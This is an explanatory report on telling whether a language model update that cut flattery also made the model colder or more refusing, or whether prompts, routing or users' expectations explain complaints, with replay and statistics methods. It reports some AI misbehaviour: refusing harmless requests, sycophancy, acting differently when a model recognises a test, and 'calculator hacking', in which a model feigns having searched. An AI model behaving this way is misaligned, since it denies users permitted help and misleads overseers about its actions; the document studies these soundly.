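# How to tell whether fixing one trait of a language model changed another, or whether something else explains users' complaints

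## What can change when a model is updated, and what each cause predicts

An update to a language model may aim to change one trait, such as a habit of flattering users. Afterwards, users often report that the model also seems colder, lazier or quicker to refuse. Sometimes the fix did cause this second change. Sometimes the second change is real but has another cause, such as new instructions that the company added to its app the same week. And sometimes the model answers exactly as before, but the people judging it have become harder to please.

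These cases produce similar complaints. Telling them apart requires knowing what sits between a user and a model, because a company can change most of it without retraining anything.

### How a request becomes an answer

When someone types a question into a chat app, the app adds other text to it. In front goes a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company. The app also includes the earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps stored notes about the user or web search results. A router then decides which model and which server will handle the request. The request also carries settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and effort, which controls how much it reasons before it answers.

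The server uses the model's weights only at this point. These are the numbers inside the model, billions of them in a large one. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The server combines them with the bundle's text to compute the answer piece by piece. In some products, a separate program called a safety classifier screens requests and can decline them, in which case the user sees a refusal.

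Everything between the user and the weights is the *product layer*, and providers adjust it often. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains in *System prompts* that its apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which the company updates periodically. These updates do not affect the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

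Routing can change which model answers in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a router in ChatGPT that chooses between fast chat models and slower reasoning models according to the context. By October 2025, ChatGPT could send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a different, non-reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that this switch happens message by message and is temporary. A user can therefore get one reply in a noticeably different voice and then return to the old model.

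Refusals can also come from outside the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with the same capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the difference is that only Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request. When this happens through the API, the developer receives a code that marks the refusal and the name of the classifier responsible.

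A model's name may not tell a user which weights are behind it. A *pinned snapshot* is a dated or numbered version that the provider promises not to alter. Other names always point to the latest version. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more measured tone and kept the name. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported that developers reached the new version through a name ending in "latest". Even a pinned name does not fix everything that affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a given model ID stay the same, but adds that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally causing small differences in behaviour.

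### Traits, and two traits moving together

A *trait* is a tendency in how a model behaves across many prompts, such as flattery, warmth or readiness to refuse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for nearly the same thing, a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. A higher share of curt replies over several hundred prompts is evidence of a trait, while one curt reply is not.

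Traits differ from capabilities. A capability is what a model can do under some prompt, while behaviour is what it does with the prompt it actually gets. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* makes this distinction in discussing *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a comparison of two GPT-4 versions that many readers took as proof that the model had lost ability. Models get their capabilities mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Fine-tuning, the cheaper stage that follows and that companies often repeat, can bring a capability out or suppress it. So a model that has turned cold can very likely still write a warm letter when asked, and a test of whether it *can* be warm would not detect the change users noticed.

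The *targeted trait* is the one an update aims to change, and every other trait is an *untargeted trait*. *Co-movement* is a shift in an untargeted trait along with the targeted one, whatever the cause. One possible cause is *trait coupling*, a link inside the model through which training that changes the targeted trait also changes an untargeted one. Most confusion about these complaints comes from assuming that co-movement must be due to trait coupling.

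Fixing one trait could plausibly change another. Developers usually cannot match a single weight to a single trait, so training that changes the weights for one purpose may also affect other traits. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, one of the researchers behind the 2023 comparison, likened fine-tuning to gene editing, in which a change intended for one outcome can affect others.

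### An invented example

This report uses one invented case throughout. A company offers a language model through a chat app, a coding tool and an API. Users have complained that the current version, snapshot A, flatters them by praising weak poems and doomed business plans. The company trains A further on examples of friendly but candid replies and releases it as snapshot B. B replaces A as the default everywhere, but both snapshots remain available under pinned names in the API. The same round of training also included new safety examples, and in the same week the company revised the chat app's system prompt.

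Users agree that B flatters less, and flattery is the targeted trait. They also say that B is colder and refuses harmless requests, such as questions about sharpening a kitchen knife. Warmth and readiness to refuse harmless requests are untargeted traits.

### Six explanations

The cause may be *changed users or expectations*, with B behaving no differently in these two respects. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call a tie or reject both as bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of 17.1%. The same voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers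 were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Voters' preferences between two models were more stable than their judgments of whether the answers were bad, which is a good reason to show users answers from A and B together instead of asking them to rate B.

A drift that slow would not produce a wave of complaints in the week of a release. But a release can change expectations quickly in other ways. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that reactions to new models depended on trust, access, continuity and emotional attachment as well as on the model. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) reports that reviewers of a chatbot app often expressed dissatisfaction by comparing the new version with earlier ones. In the invented case, some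 users may also have experienced A's flattery as warmth, and may be using "colder" to describe the correction they were promised.

A *serving or routing fault* means that a request did not reach the intended weights, or that the servers ran those weights incorrectly. For example, some requests for B might go to a smaller model. Anthropic tells developers that if a previously stable model ID starts to behave unexpectedly, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update, though such an update need not be a fault. Chatbots' answers also vary over time without any announced release. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) lists changes in routing, model updates and web search among the possible reasons. For four of the chatbot configurations in that study, judgments of presidential actions made 25 days apart were closer to each other than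 to another model's judgments on the same day. If that holds more widely, sending a request to the wrong model should change the answer more than ordinary drift does.

In a *product-layer change*, the serving system works correctly, but the company has changed what surrounds the weights: the system prompt, a default setting, the memory feature, or the routing rules. A new line in the chat app's prompt that asks for short answers could make B sound cold. A stricter classifier could cause refusals that don't come from B's weights. Bugs in one product's own code, such as a mistake in how an app trims the conversation history, also belong here, because they affect users of that product rather than everyone who uses the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool in the spring of 2026 to three such changes, none of which affected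 the API.

In all the remaining explanations, the cause is in the weights. One is *another change in the same update*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them into a single updated model. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI's explanation is that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused this in combination. In the invented case, the obvious candidate for the cause of the refusals is the batch of safety examples. If those examples caused the refusals, the flattery fix did not, even though both changes were introduced in B.

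*General training drift* is the shift in traits that further training causes, whatever its target. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three open models towards one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured how the others changed. Part of the shift recurred whichever trait they chose. On average, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, showed less care for the user and refused fewer harmful requests after training. If the invented model resembled Qwen3.5-9B, drift could explain B's coldness but probably not extra refusals.

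The last candidate is *trait coupling* itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the model's side of real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content, and trained five models on the result. Wrong answers on four sets of factual and medical questions became 7.43 percentage points more likely on average, and the warm models agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except for one drop in the smallest model. The researchers then trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and reliability stayed about the same or improved. This rules out the explanation that any training on those conversations would have made the models less reliable.

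The finding that warmth brings flattery is only weak evidence that reducing flattery brings coldness. When Hunter and colleagues trained models on sample answers, the effect of trait X on trait Y was a poor guide to the effect of Y on X, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). They also point out that examples written to teach one trait carry hints of many others, so their study cannot cleanly separate a link between traits inside the model from what the model learned directly from the data. If the company's candid replies were also curt, B may have learned curtness from them directly.

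### What each explanation predicts

Five tests can help distinguish these explanations. A *replay* sends the same stored prompts to pinned A and pinned B under the same conditions and compares the answers. A *check of model identity* establishes which model and settings produced the answers people complained about. A *comparison across deployment surfaces* runs the same prompts through the chat app, the coding tool and the API. A *comparison with neutral training* trains copies of A on data chosen to teach no particular trait and measures how much they change. An *ablation of the fix* rebuilds B without the flattery training but keeps the rest of the update. Outsiders can do the replay and much of the comparison across surfaces, but the ablation requires the company's training data.

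The entries below cover only the untargeted traits, since flattery should differ between A and B anyway. They also assume the replay goes through the API without the app's system prompt.

| Explanation | Replay on pinned snapshots | Check of model identity | Comparison across deployment surfaces | Comparison with neutral training | Ablation of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed users or expectations | A and B answer alike | B answered, with the usual settings | No shift on any surface | No shift in the weights to compare | No effect |
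| Serving or routing fault | A and B answer alike when the servers work properly | Often a wrong model or wrong settings on some requests | Shift only on the affected route, often intermittent | No shift in the weights to compare | No effect; repairing the fault ends the shift |
| Product-layer change | A and B answer alike | Usually B, but with a new prompt, setting or routing rule | Shift on the changed surface, none in the API | No shift in the weights to compare | No effect; restoring the old prompt or setting ends the shift |
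| Another change in the same update | B differs from A | B answered | Shift wherever B runs | Shift beyond what neutral training gives | Shift remains; removing the other change ends it |
| General training drift | B differs from A | B answered | Shift wherever B runs | Neutral copies move the same way by a similar amount | Shift remains if neutral data take the place of the fix |
| Trait coupling | B differs from A | B answered | Shift wherever B runs | Shift beyond what neutral training gives | Shift shrinks or disappears, and flattery returns |

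If A and B answer alike in the replay, the weights are probably not the cause. If they differ, three explanations in the table remain, and the replay cannot distinguish between them. The identity check can pass even when the right weights are running incorrectly. The ablation has to replace the flattery examples with neutral data, because otherwise the rebuilt model will have had less training than B and will have drifted less for that reason alone.

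Replay settings can also hide a difference between models. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, as long as no more than three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A finding that A and B answer alike therefore applies only to the settings used in the replay, and the prediction ought to name them.

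### Writing the predictions down first

An investigator who has already seen the results can fit almost any of them to a favourite theory. If the replay shows no difference, a defender of the company will say that users imagined the coldness, and a critic will say that the replay left out the app's system prompt. Both could be right. The two sides can avoid this deadlock if each states beforehand which result would count against its explanation.

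Intuition is also a poor substitute for a test. Hunter and colleagues asked a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, to forecast which traits would move when others were trained, without access to the results. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with what happened, while forecasts based on how other models had responded to the same training reached 0.71. The prediction that a less flattering model will be colder also rests on intuition, and it seems obvious partly because users have already reported the coldness.

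Choosing what to measure after looking at the data can also mislead, because if someone measures twenty traits, one or two may well appear to shift by chance. Kaplan chose two of seven dimensions of behaviour for the main study because they had shown the clearest shifts in a preliminary run, so Kaplan wrote new questions for them and reported only the results from those questions. The method also includes an equivalence test, in which the investigator decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change.

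For the invented case, a useful note would set the prompts, settings and scoring before anyone runs B. It would define "refuses harmless requests" as, say, the share of 300 ordinary requests that the model declines. Its definition of warmth would exclude praise, because otherwise the flattery fix would count as a loss of warmth by definition. The note would also state how large a shift matters and include the relevant rows of the table, with the company's flattery fix, safety examples and revised system prompt named in them.

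### Several causes at once

The table describes pure cases, but several of the six explanations can apply to the same update, and often do. Users' standards may have been rising for months before B arrived. Any further training causes some drift, so a coupled trait will usually have drifted as well. The useful measure is how much of the shift remains after subtracting the drift that neutral training produces. The three changes to Claude Code affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic says that together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

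Causes can also share a mechanism. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar, though smaller and less consistent, loss of reliability when they left the weights unchanged and only asked two models for warmth in a system prompt. A company could therefore change two traits together by editing a prompt. The replay through the API would then show no difference, which would rule out the new weights as the cause but would not show that the two traits are independent.

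Causes may offset each other. If a revised system prompt asks for a friendly tone, chat app users might not notice a coldness that developers see in the API. If both the app and the API show a shift but the app's is larger, the cause probably lies partly in the weights and partly in the app. The two complaints about B may also have different causes, so each needs its own set of predictions. For example, a new prompt that asks for a shorter style might explain the coldness, while the safety examples might explain the refusals.

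## Replaying fixed prompts on the old and new snapshots

The replay is usually the first test to run because it takes little effort. People often paste one annoying prompt into both versions and post the two answers. That shows very little, because a model's output is partly random, so a single pair of answers may differ even if the versions are the same.

### Choosing the prompts

Prompts can come from complaints or from ordinary use. Both are worth replaying, but the investigator should report the two sets separately.

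Complaint prompts show whether a complaint can be reproduced. If a user reports that B refused a question about sharpening a kitchen knife, the investigator sends that question to both snapshots several times. B may refuse every time, once in five tries, or never. If B does refuse but A refuses just as often, the user has found a real flaw, but one that both snapshots share.

Complaint prompts cannot show the size of the change. Suppose the company draws 400 harmless prompts at random from ordinary use and, for simplicity, that each snapshot either always refuses a given prompt or never does. Both snapshots refuse 8 of the prompts, only A refuses another 8, and only B refuses 28. A's refusal rate is then 16 in 400, or 4%, and B's is 36 in 400, or 9%. Complaints about the update will come almost entirely from people who sent one of the 28 prompts that only B refuses, because hardly anyone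 complains about requests that B has started to answer. Replaying only complaint prompts would therefore show the refusal rate rising from 0% to 100%, when the true rise is 5 percentage points.

Chance exaggerates the change further. If B refuses some prompt one time in five, the users who complain are the ones who got a refusal. The investigator should set aside the answer that provoked the complaint and count only new ones. Choosing what to measure because it looked dramatic has a similar effect. Kaplan concentrated on two dimensions of behaviour because of shifts in a preliminary run. The larger shift was about 18 points in that run and 12 on new questions.

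Prompts on which the *old* model failed are biased the other way, since they leave out requests on which only the new model fails. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a comparison at OpenAI of two sets of prompts: real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave, and a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the selected prompts in 7, which is about the number expected by chance.

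Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests.

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the rates of undesirable behaviour were within roughly a factor of three of the rates in ChatGPT, which is accurate enough to detect a large change but not a small one. In the related tests by Williams and colleagues, results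 from WildChat correctly identified the better behaved of two models only 64% of the time. WildChat is a poor source of prompts for investigating complaints about a coding tool, because few of its conversations involve tools or long tasks. About 3% of the sampled conversations contain only a greeting, so it is sensible to filter some out, provided the investigator fixes the rule before seeing any answers.

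### Storing the whole input

The stored prompt has to include everything the model received: the system prompt if there was one, the settings, any search results or files, and all the earlier turns. The earlier turns matter because some traits hardly show in a first reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 WildChat conversations in which the first violation comes after the opening.

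In a multi-turn replay, the old model's earlier replies can influence the new model's next one. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined how behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy carry over from earlier turns to later ones, and found less carryover with shuffled topics. If A has praised a user's poem three times, B may praise it again in the fourth reply, even though B would not have praised it in the first. Replaying only A's conversations could therefore understate how much the fix reduced flattery, and perhaps any increase in coldness as well.

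Williams and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own. The most affected behaviour was about 2.5 times as common in one set as in the other. So it is worth replaying some conversations from A's period, some from B's, and some with only a single message. If B refuses more often than A in all three groups, the conversation history is probably not the cause.

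### Calling both snapshots

Both calls should use pinned snapshot names, because the model behind a name that points to the latest version can change. Whether a pinned snapshot stays fixed needs a separate check. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used an API name ending in "latest" to test how far ChatGPT-5 encouraged or resisted delusional thinking. They ran the test twice, two months apart, and the second set of results reversed the first.

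The investigator should send the requests to A and B over the same few days, in random order. If A runs on Monday and B on Friday, a change to the provider's servers in between will look like a difference between the snapshots. Kaplan, who ran open models on rented servers, found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is more than half of the 5-point rise in the invented case.

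Each prompt needs several answers from each snapshot, at the temperature users normally get. Lowering the temperature makes the answers vary less, but it also changes the behaviour being tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against lowering it just to reduce variation.

It also helps to run the prompts through A twice. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and a difference between A and B would have to exceed roughly that much to suggest a real change. In their 2023 comparison of GPT versions, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the same opinion questions. The March snapshot's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June snapshot's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than either snapshot's answers varied between runs.

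### Scoring without knowing the version

A person or another model then labels each answer. The scorer should see all the answers shuffled together, without version names, and apply the same instructions to each. An imperfect scorer can still measure a difference fairly because, as Kaplan argues, biases that affect both versions equally cancel in the comparison. Warmth is harder to score than refusal, which is usually easy to recognize. Kaplan's scoring model agreed with reviewers on whether a reply refused in 71 of 72 cases.

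Scoring errors do not cancel when they depend on something else that changed. If the scorer tends to mistake short replies for refusals, and B writes shorter replies, the scorer will report refusals that never happened. To catch this, people should check a sample of the labels for each snapshot separately. Even with the version name hidden, someone who has read a hundred of A's compliments may recognise its style. Sheahan and Carroll did not tell their judge, an OpenAI model, which company's model had written the answers, but still warned that it might favour other OpenAI models. The investigator should keep every answer so that a different scorer can go over them later.

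### Working out the size of the shift

The company replays its 400 ordinary prompts through the API with no system prompt and collects five answers to each from both snapshots. Flattery falls from 30% of answers to 12%, and refusals of harmless requests rise from 4% to 9%.

To see whether the rise could be luck, the investigator takes one prompt at a time. If A refuses a prompt in one of five tries and B in three, the difference for that prompt is 60% minus 20%, or 40 points. The average of the 400 differences is 5 points. Most of them are zero and a few are large, and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, is 30 points. (The simplified case above, with its 28 and 8 prompts, gives almost the same figure.) The standard error measures how far the average would typically vary from one random set of 400 prompts to another:

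standard error = 30 / √400 = 1.5 points

95% interval = 5 ± 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.1 to 7.9 points

The interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the extra refusals, but there could plausibly be as few as 2 or as many as 8 per hundred requests. The fall in flattery is clear. Even if the prompt-by-prompt differences in flattery had a standard deviation of 60 points, which is about the most that rates of 30% and 12% allow, the interval for the fall would be 12 to 24 points.

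Five answers to the knife question are mostly evidence about that question. If B always refuses it, the second answer adds nothing to the first. Treating the 2,000 answers from each snapshot as independent would therefore make the standard error too small, at about 0.8, and give an interval of 3.5 to 6.5, half as wide as the correct one. The company could make this naive interval as narrow as it liked by sending each prompt more times, but it would still have learned about only 400 prompts.

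*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this mistake by its statistical name, pseudoreplication, and gives a formula for its size. With *n* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the correct variance (the square of the standard error) is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1) times the naive one. With five answers and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 4.2, so 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. The mistake is common and large. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found naive standard errors 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, though that correction also covers other sources of error. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, cites cases where allowing for repeated answers more than tripled the standard error.

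The calculation should also treat each group of rewordings as a unit. If twelve users ask how to sharpen a knife, each in different words, their prompts provide little more information than one prompt would. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions and found that the similarity among answers to the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

Repeated answers do have some value, because they reduce the part of the noise that comes from the model's own randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this part from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. For a replay with *N* prompts and *k* answers per prompt from each snapshot, the two combine like this:

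standard error² = (*b*² + *w*²/*k*) / *N*

Here *b*² is how much the true difference between A and B varies from prompt to prompt, and *w*² is the random variation in a single pair of answers. Suppose *b*² is 820 and *w*² is 400. With five answers each, the bracket comes to 900, the square of the 30 points above. Doubling the answers to ten per prompt would lower the standard error only from 1.5 to 1.47. Doubling the number of prompts instead would take the same number of calls and lower it to 1.06. Extra answers help more when a model's answers to the same prompt vary widely, as they did in Kaplan's study, and a small trial run will show whether they do. More prompts always help, because they reduce the error from both *b*² and *w*².

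Sending the same prompts to both snapshots also reduces the standard error. Any model is more likely to refuse some prompts than others, and taking the difference on each prompt removes that variation. In the simplified case, using a separate set of 400 prompts for each snapshot would raise the standard error from 1.5 to about 1.7. The reduction is larger when A and B tend to refuse the same prompts.

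The replay would probably have missed a true rise of 2 points in the refusal rate. By Kaplan's rule, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.2 points here. Having the same chance of detecting a shift half that size would take 1,600 prompts. If A and B had refused equally often in this replay, the company could have said only that any change was probably smaller than about 2.5 points.

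### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A replay can follow all these steps and still mislead if the test questions are lopsided. The best-known example dates from July 2023, when many users had been convinced for months that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API, with the system prompt left at its default. When the models were asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between snapshots, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

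Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes and none with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime as well. The June version called nearly everything composite, and GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. All four snapshots were mostly guessing, and the updates had changed which answer they guessed.

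The programming result had a similar flaw. The June version had begun to wrap its programs in the markup that chat apps use to display code, and the test failed any answer with extra text.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper in August, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy then showed a smaller but still large drop, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A table in the same version gives 49.6% for June, but either figure is about what a constant guess would score. GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. When the researchers stripped the extra text from GPT-4's programs, the share that passed rose from 52% for the old snapshot to 70% for the new one.

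The March version seemed to be guessing on the critics' composites but looked fairly competent on the new ones, probably because the new ones were easier. Roughly 19 in 20 composites in that range have a factor below 30, and the March version could identify 5 as a factor of 9,175. It usually wrote out its steps, as the prompt requested, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version left out the steps and answered in about four characters. The critics had also reproduced this change, but they noted that even when a model listed the possible factors, it often did not check them.

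The revised paper attributes much of the change to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions. That is a fair reply about the programs, since the prompt asked for code only and the added markup could break software that relied on the output. But some of the new evidence has the same problem as the original evidence. Compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, apparently because the June version capitalized the answer inside the brackets.

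By then the two sides held similar views. Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the paper, confirmed that he and his colleagues were not suggesting OpenAI had deliberately made the model worse. His co-author James Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated that there was no evidence of lost capability but that behaviour had changed on certain prompts.

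A replay should therefore use a balanced set of test items, so that a model cannot score well or badly just by favouring one kind of answer. In the invented case, 400 harmless prompts can reveal extra refusals, but they cannot show whether B has become worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or simply refuses more of everything. To find out, the company also needs requests that a model *should* refuse. Likewise, a test of flattery needs some good poems, because a model that criticises everything would appear to have stopped flattering if it were tested only on weak ones.

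### A difference without a cause

The critics' objections did not apply to other results in the 2023 study, and these are closer to the complaints about B. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The revised paper adds an opinion survey of 1,506 mostly harmless questions, on which GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. So it answered fewer of the questions it should avoid and also fewer ordinary poll questions. The drop on sensitive questions is reasonably secure even with only 100 questions, because treating the March and June answers as separate samples gives an interval of 7 to 25 points. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8% on the same questions, but the interval for that rise is about 0 to 12 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

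None of this shows why the traits changed together. Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, which may or may not have been part of the weights. The change on prime numbers also had competing explanations. In Scientific American, Kathy McKeown of Columbia University suggested that training for safety might have made the model less talkative about primes as a side effect, while Kapoor suggested that the new training data might have contained fewer primes. McKeown's explanation would be something like trait coupling, and Kapoor's would be another change in the same update. Both fit the results, and replaying more prompts would not have decided between them.

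Similarly, the company's replay in the invented case shows that B refuses more harmless requests than A, but all three explanations that attribute the change to the weights are still possible. The replay also used no system prompt, so the 4% and 9% figures don't measure how often B refuses in the chat app.

### Replays of newer models

In the largest recent replay study, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the next model write the reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

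One of their findings strongly supports replaying prompts instead of comparing a company's logs from before and after a release. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of that variation. Whatever the cause, a company that compared the week before B's release with the week after could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the update.

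The study also shows that a replay can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations and compared the results with the originals. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this test, which involved no change of model, so they came from the replay setup.

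Tools make this harder, since a replayed model may try to open a file or web page that has changed. The researchers used another model to imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. In the replays, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. This comparison is convincing because GPT-5.4's replays of its own sessions roughly matched the original rates of misbehaviour.

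### When the old snapshot has been withdrawn

Providers retire old snapshots, sometimes before anyone has settled what changed. In 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months. The best protection is to run a broad set of prompts on A while it is still available, save the complete inputs and every answer, and later send the same inputs to B.

The comparison then spans two periods, and something in the serving system may have changed between them. A third snapshot, C, can help if the company ran it alongside A and can still call it. Suppose B's refusal rate is now 5 percentage points higher than A's was, and C's is 2 points higher than it was then. If changes in the serving system affect both models alike, they may account for roughly 2 of the 5 points. Without such a snapshot, the company can replay conversations that B has already had and compare B's new answers with the logged ones. If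 they differ systematically, the replay setup is introducing a difference that will also affect the comparison with A's old answers.

If nobody ran a test set on A in time, logged conversations are the next best source. The company can randomly sample A's conversations and have B generate new replies, with the earlier turns intact. Outsiders depend on what others have published. WildChat contains real answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the critics in 2023 could examine the March version's reasoning because the researchers had released their data. Users' screenshots are much weaker evidence because they rarely show the full input and people save the answers that struck them. A screenshot can prove that A once answered the knife question, but not how often it would have refused.

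## Checking which model answered and with what settings

A replay compares A with B only if the requests meant for B reached B's weights and ran with the intended settings. Complaints need a similar check, because a user who says that B refused a question about kitchen knives may have been talking to another model.

### What to record

The best evidence is the log of the individual request. In February 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed one afternoon that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and posted the result on the forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026). The log of a completed response listed the model as GPT-5.2, although the user had expected GPT-5.3-Codex.

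Monthly totals are less useful. In *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose settings specified GPT-5.5 reports that the usage page listed GPT-5.4 for most of 8,558 turns. The user could not tell whether Codex had rerouted the requests or the page had mislabelled them.

An investigator running a replay should therefore keep a record of every request:

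| Item | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Request a pinned name; save it along with the name in the response | The two can differ |
| Provider | Use the same company and the same access route for A and B | Two companies may run the same open model differently |
| Time | Save the time and time zone | Some faults last only hours |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Set them explicitly, with the same values for A and B | Defaults can change |
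| Output limit | Leave room for complete answers; save the reason each answer ended | A truncated answer can look curt |
| Tools | Allow the same tools, or none; save what they returned | Search results can change an answer |
| Request ID | Save it | The provider can use it to find the request in its own logs |

The system prompt and reasoning effort need the same check. The log should also keep error messages separate from answers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its API can return an error when it flags a request to certain models, sometimes partway through an answer. Such an error should not count as a refusal by B.

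The replay itself can trigger this kind of interference. A balanced test includes requests that a model *should* refuse, and OpenAI says that if an account using GPT-5.6 has recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems consider risky, every request from that account may get extra checks, including harmless ones. Finishing the harmless prompts before starting the others is therefore safer.

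The model name in a response is only the provider's label, and it can be wrong. The name a model gives when asked is even weaker evidence, since a system prompt can set it.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The server converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, then:

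probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose two tokens lead the rest by a wide margin, with scores of 10.00 and 9.99. At a temperature of 1, each has a probability of about a half. At 0.01, the first is chosen about 73% of the time. At zero, the server takes the token with the highest score, so identical requests should get identical answers.

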